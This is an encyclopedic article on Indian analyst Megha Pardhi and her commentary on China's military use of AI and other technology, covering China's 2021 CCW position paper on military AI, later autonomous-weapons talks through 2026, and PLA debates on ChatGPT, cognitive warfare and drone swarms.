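# Megha Pardhi's career and writing on China's military use of technology

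## Education, career and subjects of research

Megha Pardhi is an Indian analyst who studies China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and their use of new technology. She trained as an engineer before turning to international relations, and worked as a research analyst in China studies at the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank in Bangalore. Her traceable work is mostly short commentary, including a 2021 article on China's proposal to regulate military AI and a 2022 article with Arjun Gargeyas on the PLA's plans for new technology. She also writes *China Tech Dispatch*, a newsletter on what Chinese military authors publish about technology and war.

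Little else about her is public. The biographical sources are a few staff pages and author notes, most of them undated, and they conflict on whether she still works at Takshashila.

### From engineering to China

Pardhi took her first degree in electronics and telecommunication engineering at the Maharashtra Institute of Technology in Pune, then a master's in politics and international relations at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi. Takshashila Institution's staff page, *Megha Pardhi*, lists both degrees without years and gives her languages as Hindi, English, Marathi and Mandarin Chinese. Her engineering degree overlaps with her later subject, since radio links, sensors and networks are much of what modern armies try to protect and disrupt. Her Mandarin is even more relevant, because her newsletter quotes PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, in Chinese with an English translation.

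Pardhi held four internships. She interned at India's Ministry of External Affairs and at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, before becoming a research intern at the Institute of Chinese Studies in Delhi while studying for her master's. The institute's profile, *Megha Pardhi*, dates from that internship and mentions a scholarship to the 2020 conference of the Harvard Project for Asian and International Relations, as well as the China-India Youth Dialogue of 2020, so the internship was in or around that year. The profile's list of earlier posts does not include her internship at the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, which therefore probably came later, shortly before her time at Takshashila.

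The youth dialogue took place at the Chinese embassy, and Pardhi also represented India at a similar event at the embassy of Azerbaijan. Her stated interests at the time were technology and international relations, the foreign policies of India and China, and international relations theory, but not the PLA. She seems to have developed her military specialism later, at the Observer Research Foundation or at Takshashila.

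### Takshashila and after

The Takshashila Institution teaches public policy and publishes research on it. Its *Research* page covers advanced biology, economic policy, the geopolitics of high technology, military technology and several other fields. Pardhi belonged to the Indo-Pacific Studies programme, according to the institution's notice *Megha Pardhi*. China is the programme's main subject, and its analysts write about the Chinese economy and diplomacy as well as the army. The institution's *Commentary* page, for instance, has pieces on China's growth figures, its pressure on Taiwan and its trade talks with India.

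Manoj Kewalramani chaired the programme as of June 2024, according to USCC's *Manoj Kewalramani* (2024), a biography on the website of a US congressional commission on China. He wrote *Smokeless War* (2021), a book on how China handled the politics of the Covid-19 pandemic. According to ORCA's profile *Manoj Kewalramani*, he also wrote a weekly newsletter that tracks China from an Indian point of view. He and Gargeyas, also a Takshashila author, are Pardhi's two traceable collaborators.

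Others at the institution have also studied the PLA. Suyash Desai, another Takshashila author, later co-wrote a 2025 study of the PLA for the think tank Carnegie India. Anushka Saxena has since covered its reorganisations and purges for the Indo-Pacific programme.

Takshashila has not published the dates of Pardhi's employment, but it now writes on its staff page that she "was" a research analyst there. The South China Morning Post and Asia Times author pages, both titled *Megha Pardhi*, still list her in the post. Takshashila's page is the better guide, because somebody there had to change the verb, whereas a newspaper has little reason to update an author note once the article is out.

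It is unclear when she left Takshashila. She was probably still there in August 2022, because Takshashila lists an article she published that month with Kewalramani among its own commentary. On 9 April 2023, returning to her newsletter after a break of more than seven months, she introduced herself as "a research analyst with a focus on China's military" and named no institution. Reletter, a newsletter directory, preserves this introduction in its entry *China Tech Dispatch*. She may have left by then, or may only have regarded the newsletter as her own. Reletter's author note, from about late May 2026, gives her old Takshashila title, "Research Analyst (China Studies)", but no employer. There is no public record of a later post, though she was still publishing in May 2026.

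### The army she studies and its vocabulary

Takshashila says she researches the PLA and the military role of emerging technologies, such as AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing. It also lists information warfare, which it divides into electronic, cyber and cognitive warfare. Electronic warfare is the fight over the radio spectrum, for example by jamming a radar or a radio link. Cyber warfare targets computers and networks. Cognitive warfare tries to shape how an opponent's soldiers, leaders or public perceive events and make decisions.

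The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party, and to the state only through the party. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands it. The PLA has been restructuring since the turn of the century, and Gokhale, Desai and colleagues (2025) find in *The People's Liberation Army in the 2020s* that the restructuring sped up after Xi took over the commission.

One of these reforms directly affects Pardhi's field. For eight years the PLA kept its space, cyber and electronic warfare units in a single body, the Strategic Support Force. On 19 April 2024 it split that force into an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, a change that Saxena analysed for Nikkei Asia. Pardhi wrote most of her known work before that date, and anything in it about information warfare concerns the PLA as it was then organised.

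Two PLA terms recur in her work. *Informatized warfare* (from the Chinese *xinxihua*) is war that depends on information networks, sensors and communications. The side that sees first and passes what it sees to its weapons fastest is expected to beat a side with more tanks. *Intelligentized warfare* (*zhinenghua*) is a later form of war in which AI and autonomous systems are central.

In an informatized force, for example, a drone sends video back over a data link, a person picks out the target, and the network carries the coordinates to a gun crew. In an intelligentized force, software aboard a group of drones divides up the search area, recognises likely targets and reassigns the work when a drone is lost, while a person supervises the group.

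In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV aired details of a swarm test by the PLA's National University of Defence Technology in which a single soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviews the concerns of Chinese defence experts. They doubt that the PLA can keep its networks secure and its communications open in a high-intensity war, and they see weaknesses in its military data, its high-end sensors and its testing of AI systems. The number of drones is therefore probably less important than the reliability of the radio link a swarm depends on, and a televised trial is weak evidence of how that link would hold up against enemy jamming.

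PLA authors often use the terms "informatized" and "intelligentized" warfare together, rather than for two successive kinds of war. A 2026 PLA Daily article, for example, sets its argument against a background of "informatized and intelligentized warfare". Pardhi, who discusses the article in China Tech Dispatch's *Modern Joint Operations* (2026), treats the phrase as standard language for the present era. Intelligentization also underpins the military goal that Xi has set for 2035, according to *China Accelerates Modernization* (2025), an analysis of the lessons the PLA draws from the war in Ukraine.

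*Dual-use technology* has both civilian and military uses. The summary of Pardhi's article with Gargeyas gives AI and big data as examples. Small drones are another, because better batteries and a stronger data link help both a surveyor inspecting a pipeline and a platoon looking behind enemy lines. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), such improvements in Chinese commercial drones allow reconnaissance at ranges that small drones could not manage before.

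The "dual-use" label can be applied too broadly, and understanding Pardhi's subject requires distinguishing dual-use products from weapon components made by commercial firms. The same study describes a module from a small company, Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, that gives a ten-inch quadcopter "autonomous target recognition" for what the company calls AI visual strike. The institute finds a civilian market for the module hard to imagine and suspects that the company is seeking PLA contracts. The parts inside may well be dual-use, but the module itself is a weapon component.

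### Other writing

Apart from the newsletter and the two articles already mentioned, only a few pieces can be identified. The most substantial is an article on party politics, Kewalramani and Pardhi (2022), *The People's Liberation Army*, which the online magazine 9DASHLINE published on 2 August 2022, about two months before that year's party congress in October. Its subtitle calls the army Xi's power base in the Communist Party's Central Committee, the body of senior officials that each party congress elects. The article starts from Mao's line that political power grows out of the barrel of a gun, and argues that Xi moved to take control of the army soon after becoming party leader in late 2012. Kewalramani and Pardhi say he did this through a 2014 conference at Gutian on political work in the army, an anti-corruption campaign that reached some of the highest-ranking officers, and the structural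 reforms.

Later events make the argument look incomplete. Xi has kept purging the army, including men who rose under him. In a piece on Takshashila Institution's later *Commentary* page, Saxena questioned the PLA's stability because of the absence of He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. A power base that needs this much purging is at least less secure than the phrase suggests, though the purges can also be read as a sign of Xi's control, since a weak leader could not remove such people. The methods that Kewalramani and Pardhi describe may have produced obedience more reliably than loyalty.

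Pardhi's clearest piece on a civilian subject is an undated Asia Times article on the "East Data West Computation" project, China's plan to process data from its crowded eastern cities in data centres in the west. According to the article's summary, the project serves green energy goals, the development of the poorer western regions and the wider aim of a "Digital China". Pardhi also discussed China's "National Computing Network" with Gargeyas in the Takshashila Institution podcast episode *China's National Computing Network*. India Together's *Podcasts from Takshashila Institution* lists the episode under the series All Things Policy. The episode describes the network as recently announced. Beijing launched the data project in February 2022, so the conversation probably dates from that year.

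It was reasonable to take the project seriously. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, places it fourth among national transfer schemes, after those for water, electricity and gas, and calls the data it moves and processes key to AI. The case for the project was that in 2022 the east had 80% of China's computing power, while the west had 70% of its renewable energy. Those figures come from ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, which harshly criticises the result. ChinaTalk argues that officials coined the slogan before anyone knew where AI data centres would be practical, and that they are now backing away from it. Pardhi's summary mostly describes the project's aims, and that description still holds. Its one forecast, that the project will contribute to "Digital China", looks less certain.

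Even with these pieces, civilian technology policy is a minor part of Pardhi's work. The twelve issue titles she listed in *China Tech Dispatch* between May 2022 and April 2023 also suggest this. All of them include a military topic, and five also include a civilian policy topic, such as rules for online streamers, the protection of minors on the internet or the export of data. None mentions technical standards for AI, and no other traceable publication of hers deals with them.

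Takshashila also lists The Diplomat, Firstpost, Deccan Herald, Hindustan Times, the Observer Research Foundation and the Institute of Chinese Studies among the outlets that have published her writing. It gives no titles or dates, and no individual article in the four newspapers and magazines has been found. Takshashila Institution's *Megha Pardhi quoted in an article in The Next Web* records that the Dutch technology site drew on her Asia Times article about China's proposal to regulate military AI.

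## China's 2021 proposal to regulate military AI

In December 2021 Pardhi wrote an article for Asia Times about a paper that China had just submitted to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1981 UN framework treaty to which members have so far added five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a new protocol.

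These states have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack, for more than ten years. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that by 2019 the states had agreed that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, applies to LAWS, and that humans remain responsible for using them. They still have no agreed definition of LAWS.

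Li Song, China's arms control ambassador, presented the Chinese paper on 13 December 2021 at the convention's Sixth Review Conference in Geneva. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, describes it as China's first position paper on regulating military AI. China had already submitted a paper on LAWS in 2018, but the new one covered military uses of AI in general.

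### What China asked for

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) lists China's requests under eight headings. China asks states, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It says they should never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, and that their weapons should comply with humanitarian law. It also says that "relevant weapon systems" must stay under human control and that states should try to make sure a person can suspend them at any time.

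China also asked states to restrict the military use of AI data, train operators, sort military applications into tiers and regulate each accordingly, and avoid fielding technology too early. It asked developed countries to help developing ones govern AI. It said that nobody should draw "ideological lines" or overstretch the idea of national security, and that states should remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology.

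China's proposal does not call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) or any other weapon, and the words "lethal" and "autonomous" do not appear in the text. It does not define military AI, set a deadline or include a way to check whether states comply. China wants a "universal international regime" but does not say whether the rules should be legally binding. The proposal also leaves human control undefined, so the term could mean that an officer approves each shot, or only that somebody can switch off a group of drones that is already searching for targets.

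Pardhi summarizes the proposal as saying that countries should "debate, discuss, and perhaps eschew the weaponization of AI". Even with the "perhaps", "eschew" is generous to Beijing, because China assumes in the paper that states will go on "developing advanced weapon systems" and asks only that they do so responsibly.

### Why Beijing made the proposal

Pardhi regards words such as "ethics", "multilateralism" and "openness and inclusiveness" as standard jargon with which Beijing wants to "project itself as a responsible international player". She also thinks China sees itself as a setter of norms, and that it took the lead in shaping the debate by raising the subject.

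Beijing surely wants to look responsible, as does every government that submits a paper on arms control, so that motive explains little. China did not start the discussion of LAWS, which CCW states had been holding for years, but it was early to address military AI as a whole. According to Bruun and colleagues, policymakers elsewhere took up that broader subject in earnest only from 2023. Other countries then took the lead. The United States led a political declaration on responsible military use in 2023, and the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025.

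Pardhi then offers three possible motives. The PLA may already have the level of AI it wants, which she thinks unlikely. It may expect to reach that level by the time states reach an agreement. The third motive, which she considers likely, is that Beijing fears it cannot catch up with others or lacks confidence in its own capabilities. She gives no evidence for this ranking. She also mentions reports that China might be ahead of the US in integrating AI into its military. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of falling behind, though a country can be ahead and still doubt that its systems work.

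The three motives should lead to different behaviour. A country that is ahead should want rules soon that keep its rivals from acquiring what it has. A country that wants more time should support talks in principle but delay them in practice, and its drafts should exempt the systems it is still developing. A country that fears falling behind should press for limits on whatever the leader does best and for access to the leader's technology.

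The wording of the 2021 paper best fits a motive of fear, because a country confident of winning has little reason to ask others to give up "absolute military advantage". The passage about barriers in science and technology, which Pardhi does not discuss, reads like a complaint about American sanctions. The US Treasury had sanctioned the Chinese facial recognition company SenseTime three days before Li spoke, as CNA reported in the same issue. The passage suggests that Beijing also wanted to use a forum on weapons to argue against restrictions on Chinese technology.

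Outside evidence also gives some support for the fear. CSET based its account of Chinese experts' worries on 59 Chinese-language journal articles published between 2020 and 2022, so PLA authors were writing about their own army's shortcomings around the time Beijing made the proposal. This is only moderate evidence, because CSET was looking for obstacles, and officers who want a bigger budget have a reason to stress them. It also shows what PLA authors thought, while the proposal came from the foreign ministry.

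China's conduct after 2021 looks more like stalling, though the motives can coexist. An offer to give up a specific weapon would reveal more about China's motives than any general statement, but the 2021 paper doesn't make one. Fear of falling behind would explain such an offer well if only the US had the weapon, but poorly if the PLA already had it in service.

### Does dual-use technology make rules impossible?

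Pardhi's main practical objection is that AI is a collective name for many techniques, most of which also have civilian uses. A developer can train a model on civilian data and then give the model to an army. Face detection used at security checkpoints can also pick out an enemy leader to kill. She concludes that "blanket regulation on AI is not possible", and that the caveats in China's proposal might in effect make it meaningless.

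This is a strong objection to rules about data or software, and especially to China's request that states restrict the military use of AI data, because an outsider can hardly tell from a finished model where its training data came from.

The objection that AI also has civilian uses is much weaker against rules about what an army may do with it. In a 2025 report that Bruun and colleagues summarise, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a rule would apply whether the software that analyses the warning data was first written for a bank or for a missile command. Many of the states that sent Guterres their views wanted rules based on how AI is used rather than on the technology itself. The CCW's 1995 protocol is a precedent, since it bans laser weapons designed to blind people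 permanently but leaves surgeons and surveyors free to use lasers.

Pardhi allows for such rules, saying that a few common ones would be prudent. China proposed regulating military AI by tiers and categories, not by a blanket rule. Her objection therefore applies to parts of the proposal but not to its request for human control.

Rules on use have their own problem, which is that compliance is hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles but cannot easily tell whether the officer who approves a launch has weighed the evidence or has had ten seconds to accept a recommendation on a screen. A program that advises may also differ from one that decides by only a single setting, so the same software can fall on either side of the line. This is a milder form of the difficulty Pardhi describes.

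### The nuclear vocabulary

Two terms in the proposal remind Pardhi of nuclear arms control. One is "proliferation", which she attributes to Ambassador Li, who called for more oversight to reduce the risk of military AI proliferation. The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* also reported the remark. The word appears in the paper too, where China asks states to "mitigate the proliferation risks of military applications of AI", so Li did not improvise it, and Beijing probably chose it deliberately.

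Pardhi infers from this word that China views AI as a weapon of mass destruction, and that a few countries will therefore dictate the rules, as happened with nuclear weapons. One word may be too little evidence for these conclusions, and its wider usage supports caution.

Diplomats also speak of the proliferation of small arms, and Bruun and colleagues use "proliferation" for the spread of autonomous weapons to non-state armed groups. A government that put AI in the same class as nuclear weapons would also be unlikely to ask others only to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

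Pardhi does not mention a closer nuclear parallel. China ends the paper by defending the right of all countries to "peaceful uses" of AI, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees a similar right to nuclear energy for states that renounce nuclear weapons. The drafters may well have had nuclear diplomacy in mind, but they took from it an argument for access to technology. That fits the complaint about barriers better than it fits a belief that AI is a weapon of mass destruction.

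The other term is "no first use", a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first. China has made this promise since its first nuclear test in 1964. The phrase is not in the 2021 paper, but Pardhi finds the same idea in its statement that countries should never use military AI to start a war.

The paper's line on AI only superficially resembles a no-first-use policy, which requires an army at war to hold back its nuclear weapons until the enemy uses one. The line on AI lets a state that considers itself the defender use AI from the start of a war. Beijing would probably not apply the line to Taiwan at all, because the paper protects the territory of "other countries" and Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China.

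Pardhi also doubts the promise, for other reasons. She points out that most current military AI helps with decisions, simulations, precision or reaction time, and cannot typically start a war, although a fully autonomous system could misfire. She thinks no first use might apply to some LAWS, such as the kind China described in 2018, which could learn from its environment and exceed human expectations. But she finds the promise less than credible because military AI is so hard to define. Another difficulty is that software that sorts radar signals is already running in peacetime, so no observer could say when its "first use" took place.

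### Jargon, gibberish or ambiguity

Pardhi concludes that readers should take Beijing's talk of regulation "with a grain of salt", because AI is too important to the PLA's plans for intelligentized warfare. She cites General Lin Jianchao, a former director of the PLA's General Staff Department Office, who said in 2016 that AI could have revolutionary implications for the military. AI's importance to the PLA is a reason to doubt that China would accept tight limits, but China may want some limits, since a state can value a weapon and still want to keep it from starting a war by accident.

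Two weeks after Li's speech, The Next Web published a harsher assessment, *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021). The article quoted Pardhi on Beijing's fear of falling behind, but called China's paper "gibberish", mainly because it contains no restriction on machines that choose and fire on targets by themselves. The paper does lack a ban, but its demand that weapons stay under human control is a restriction, however loose, and other governments can quote it back at Beijing. Pardhi's view is better because she doubts China's sincerity without giving up on common rules.

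The Next Web also argues that China's military leaders are not necessarily focused on LAWS. It relies on Colonel Yuan-Chou Jin, who compares military AI to the German blitzkrieg. But Jin's institute seems to belong to Taiwan's defence university, which would make Jin an outside observer of the PLA.

Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) explain the vague language more usefully in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*. They mapped the Chinese debate from official, military and academic sources and found three principles. Chinese authors treat ethics as a matter for sovereign states more than as a universal standard, want human control under the party's leadership, and use ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation against national security.

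China's 2021 paper asks states to observe "national or regional ethical norms", a line The Next Web dismissed as obscure, but which would let each government judge its weapons by its own ethics. The principle of party control also gives Beijing a reason to keep humans in charge, because the party does not want an army that acts by itself. But that control belongs to the leadership and does not require a soldier to approve each target. China's use of ambiguity is close to what Pardhi suspected when she wrote about caveats. However, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson find that Chinese actors actively debate the ethics of military AI, so the paper's vocabulary is more than "standard jargon".

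### What happened after 2021

Pardhi expected regulations to take "significant time" because countries would hold different positions. Almost five years later, the CCW has produced no rules on autonomous weapons.

China made its own position more precise in a working paper of 2022, which Gerald Mako analyses in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). It would ban only weapons that have five traits at once:

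- they are lethal
- they are fully autonomous, so that nobody can intervene
- nobody can terminate their operation
- their effects are indiscriminate
- they evolve in ways that nobody controls

Other autonomous weapons would need only "appropriate" human involvement. A drone that finds and kills people by itself would not be banned if it had a working off switch. China would give up very little, since few commanders want a weapon they cannot stop. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) similarly note in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* that China has repeatedly supported a legal ban on LAWS, yet its understanding of how humans and machines should interact has "many shades of grey".

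China says it will support a binding treaty "when conditions are ripe", which according to Mako means after states agree on definitions and scope. Meanwhile, it has argued for narrow definitions. In the 2025 talks it joined Israel, Russia and the US in insisting on the word "lethal", which most states wanted to drop so that the rules would also cover weapons that injure people or damage objects. This behavior is consistent with playing for time, but it is weak evidence of China's particular motive because the other military powers behaved in much the same way.

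The UN General Assembly voted on two resolutions on 1 December 2025. It adopted the one on LAWS, which looked ahead to future negotiations, by 164 votes to 6, with China among the 7 states that abstained. The other, which covered military AI in general and arranged only informal exchanges, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. China neither opposed it nor abstained. Beijing seems more comfortable with broad discussion than with a step towards a treaty.

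China has also drawn back from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), whose closing documents are not binding. It endorsed the document of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not that of the second, in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, both China and the US declined to endorse the third, in A Coruña, Spain (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 states that endorsed it. More than 60 had endorsed the Seoul document, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. China prefers to discuss these matters at the UN, but that preference cannot fully explain why it drew back, because it endorsed the document in The Hague.

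The CCW expert group on LAWS adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. In October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed thirty days of negotiations over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028, as described in Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The plan failed at the Seventh Review Conference in November. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the last night of drafting. At around two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group, but the Associated Press described the same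 outcome in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, China was among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, so it was not the main obstacle this time. The US also said that Xi and President Donald Trump had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week. This is weak evidence that Beijing's position has changed, because it is second-hand and because China risks little by expressing willingness when Russia is going to object anyway.

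Pardhi was right about the pace and partly right about the cause. States' positions did differ, but most states wanted to negotiate, and the consensus rule allowed a small minority to stop them. She also expected a few countries to dictate the norms. So far no small group has been able to do so, although Russia and the US have been able to block rules on autonomous weapons.

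## How the Chinese military plans to use new technology

### The budget gap

*How emerging technologies are driving China's readiness for modern warfare* (Pardhi and Gargeyas, 2022) compares Chinese and American defence spending. Premier Li Keqiang had announced 1.45 trillion yuan (about US$230 billion) for defence that year, while the American military budget was heading for more than US$770 billion. Pardhi and Gargeyas argue that this difference creates a large gap in military power, which Beijing has tried to narrow with technology.

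Military budgets are a rough measure of power. China spent about 30 cents for every dollar the US spent at market exchange rates, but those rates understate how much a yuan buys from a Chinese shipyard. The US also spreads its forces around the world, whereas the PLA could concentrate most of its own near Taiwan. A smaller budget does not by itself explain an interest in new technology, which is expensive and helps the poorer side only if it costs much less than what it defeats.

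The most useful concept in the article is *shashoujian*, or "assassin's mace", a term for weapons that offset a stronger enemy's advantage instead of matching it. For example, a navy that cannot afford as many aircraft carriers as its opponent can buy missiles that make it dangerous for carriers to come close. Pardhi and Gargeyas also use the phrase "silver bullet", which exaggerates what such weapons can do, since the enemy can respond with better defences.

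Pardhi and Gargeyas draw their evidence from the 2010s. The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a PLA textbook, and a 2015 government white paper both mention outer space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum as areas of military concern. According to Pardhi and Gargeyas, this thinking led to the Strategic Support Force, a new branch for cyber and electronic warfare. The force is their strongest evidence, because setting up a new branch takes more commitment than publishing a strategy. But satellites, networks and radio belong to informatized warfare, so the evidence supports their account of the past decade better than their claims about AI.

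More recent evidence supports the idea that the PLA wants to offset American strengths. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many sought ways to detect ships and submarines, and others could help the PLA counter American satellites. The study also identifies a motive that Pardhi and Gargeyas leave out. The PLA wants software to help commanders make decisions partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement, a problem that a bigger budget would not quickly fix.

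### The end of the Strategic Support Force

When Xi split up the Strategic Support Force in April 2024, the new Aerospace and Cyberspace Forces came directly under the Central Military Commission, as Dahm (2024) explains in *A Disturbance in the Force*. A third new force, the Information Support Force, runs military networks. The official announcement, which Mulvaney quotes in *The PLA's New Information Support Force*, lists these three and the Joint Logistics Support Force as "arms" of the PLA, alongside the army, navy, air force and rocket force.

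It is unclear whether the Strategic Support Force failed. Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* argues that the force was probably a temporary arrangement for units that could not yet operate on their own, and that its successors kept those units and their missions. However, Xi had created the force himself, and it was the first of his military reforms that he reversed. Failure would explain the reversal as well as a planned transition would.

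Pardhi and Gargeyas cited an organisation that no longer exists as evidence that the Chinese military prioritises controlling information in battle. The reorganisation matters little for their argument, because Dahm sees in it a continued, even outsized, emphasis on that control.

### The newsletter

For *China Tech Dispatch*, Pardhi selects articles from PLA Daily and other official or state-sponsored sources, summarises them for English-speaking readers and explains why she thinks they matter. Reletter gives the newsletter's motto as "Technology and Warfare: Reading Chinese Point of View" and lists only free issues.

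Many of the 2022 issues combined several topics. The 13 June issue covered a data security agreement between China and five Central Asian countries, the control of networks, trends in intelligent warfare and quantum-proof transactions. Other issues discussed unmanned reconnaissance or ways to fight an enemy's "intelligent combat system". Pardhi published ten issues from 16 May to 22 August, then none until April 2023.

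Issue 41 of Pardhi's newsletter, "ChatGPT and Warfare", came out on 9 April 2023, and issue 42 followed two weeks later. In issue 42 she described the newsletter as fortnightly, but she didn't publish another issue for three years. She returned in spring 2026 with two issues titled "Modern Joint Operations", each about a single PLA Daily article. The new format suits her because it leaves room to test an author's claims as well as report them.

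### The ChatGPT debate of 2023

Pardhi covered ChatGPT in issue 41, four days before PLA Daily carried an article on the technology's military uses by Mao Weihao, a lecturer at the Army Command College in Nanjing. *China's military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT*, a South China Morning Post report by Zhang, called Mao's article the Chinese armed forces' first public discussion of the technology. "First" may be too strong because Pardhi's issue had already appeared, though her sources may not have been military. She continued with the topic in issue 42, ten days after Mao's article.

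Mao suggested ChatGPT could help analysts in peacetime find valuable intelligence in large amounts of internet data. In wartime it could write comprehensive battlefield reports, and it could also help plan cognitive warfare. He still thought human innovation could give an army an edge over the software.

For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a Japanese colonel, reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023 and found that 132 dealt with military AI. Some of the writers expected AI to take over command in three stages. At first, a commander would ask a language model about similar wars in history. Later, the model would turn the commander's guidance into plans for reconnaissance, firing and whole operations. In the last stage, AI would dominate decisions from planning through to combat.

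Some authors thought the last stage was likely because AI had outscored 90% of candidates in the American bar exam. That is weak evidence about command in war, where the enemy tries to hide information, because the exam gives candidates the facts of each case.

Other PLA authors raised a similar objection. They warned that a language model predicts the next word from its training data, so it may answer at random about military matters that the data do not cover. They also complained that it could not be updated in real time. That complaint is out of date, because current models can search for new information. Bad data is still a problem, because armies collect a lot of unlabelled material in war and the enemy deliberately makes some of it misleading.

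Takagi's answer is less clear than his title suggests. He finds that the PLA is well aware of AI's dangers, including accidental escalation and losing control of weapons. Some authors nevertheless argue that AI will create new forms of war in which today's problems no longer matter, just as the car ended London's problem with horse manure. They were right to expect much better models than those of 2023, but the same analogy could be used to excuse any defect in any weapon.

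Takagi compares such optimism to the mistaken theories of the 1920s that bombers alone could win a war. He also points out that Germany began developing blitzkrieg in the same decade, when tanks were still primitive, so early enthusiasm is not always wrong. One difference is that the Germans combined tanks with other forces, while the bombing theorists expected one weapon to do everything. The PLA's plans for AI may likewise depend at least as much on how well it coordinates its forces as on the quality of its models.

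*What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from Pardhi's former institution, the Takshashila Institution, is more sceptical. It describes a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and what it expects of AI. PLA authors often treat AI as a shortcut that makes up for a lack of combat experience, and this may hide weaknesses in training and in cooperation between services. The article also warns that soldiers in a conflict might rely on a language model rather than the norms and manuals they trained with.

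### Cognitive warfare

Three of the twelve newsletter titles from May 2022 to April 2023 mention cognitive warfare or a "cognitive" battle. The subject was less prominent in Takagi's sample, which had 14 articles on it and 40 on military decision-making. Pardhi may have been more interested in it than PLA Daily's writers were, although the samples are small and cover different periods.

PLA authors describe a method that resembles targeted advertising. An army first collects data about a group of people, such as their social media posts and shopping records. It uses the data to work out what might influence them, writes messages to match, and gets recommendation algorithms to show them the messages, perhaps with a deepfake video. The authors compare information to ammunition, which has to suit its target. But persuading people to stop defending their country is much harder than persuading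 them to buy a product, so the method's resemblance to advertising does not show that it would work in war.

The PLA has at least tried to buy deepfake tools. One request in the CSET study was for a system that could replace people's faces in videos, with a library of source material in at least ten languages. Another was for deepfake detection software, including four models and three sets of test data. A third was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, so the PLA does not intend to use this technology only against foreign opponents.

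Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, says that outsiders often mistake cognitive operations for an attempt at "mind control". He mainly asks whether China has built AI into its doctrine and planning in a way that affects how fast each side can make decisions. By that standard, a request for deepfake software is weaker evidence than an exercise in which commanders use it.

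### Old formations and drone swarms

The first of the 2026 issues, which Pardhi subtitled "From Bamboo Lances to Drone Swarms", is about the Mandarin Duck Formation, a Ming dynasty infantry squad in which men with shields, bamboo lances and spears protected one another. Two PLA Daily authors, Liu Zhengxu and Li Xiaoyang, use the formation to explain how a scout drone, a jamming drone and an attack drone could cover each other's weaknesses.

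Other PLA authors use mathematics to argue for swarms. McCauley (2026) reports in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* on a PLA Daily article of 17 March 2026 that applies Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat. In this model, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A swarm of 200 drones is therefore four times as strong as a swarm of 100 equally effective ones. If they fight to the end, the larger swarm wins with about 173 drones left, the square root of 200² − 100². The smaller swarm would need drones four times as effective to match the larger one.

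In the model, every drone can attack any enemy drone and can switch to a new target as soon as its current one is destroyed. This requires a working network, and the PLA authors say that swarms rely on interconnected systems. If jamming splits the battle into separate duels, a side with twice as many drones is only about twice as strong.

Issue 44, published on 17 May 2026, discusses a PLA Daily article by Jiang Ying about a much older battle. In 707 BCE Duke Zhuang of Zheng defeated King Huan of Zhou at Xuge with the "fish-scale" formation. Armies of the time usually massed their infantry behind a line of chariots. The duke instead split his infantry into small units, with groups of five foot soldiers filling the gaps between chariots. Jiang concludes that no single branch can decide a battle and that the PLA must integrate its forces more closely.

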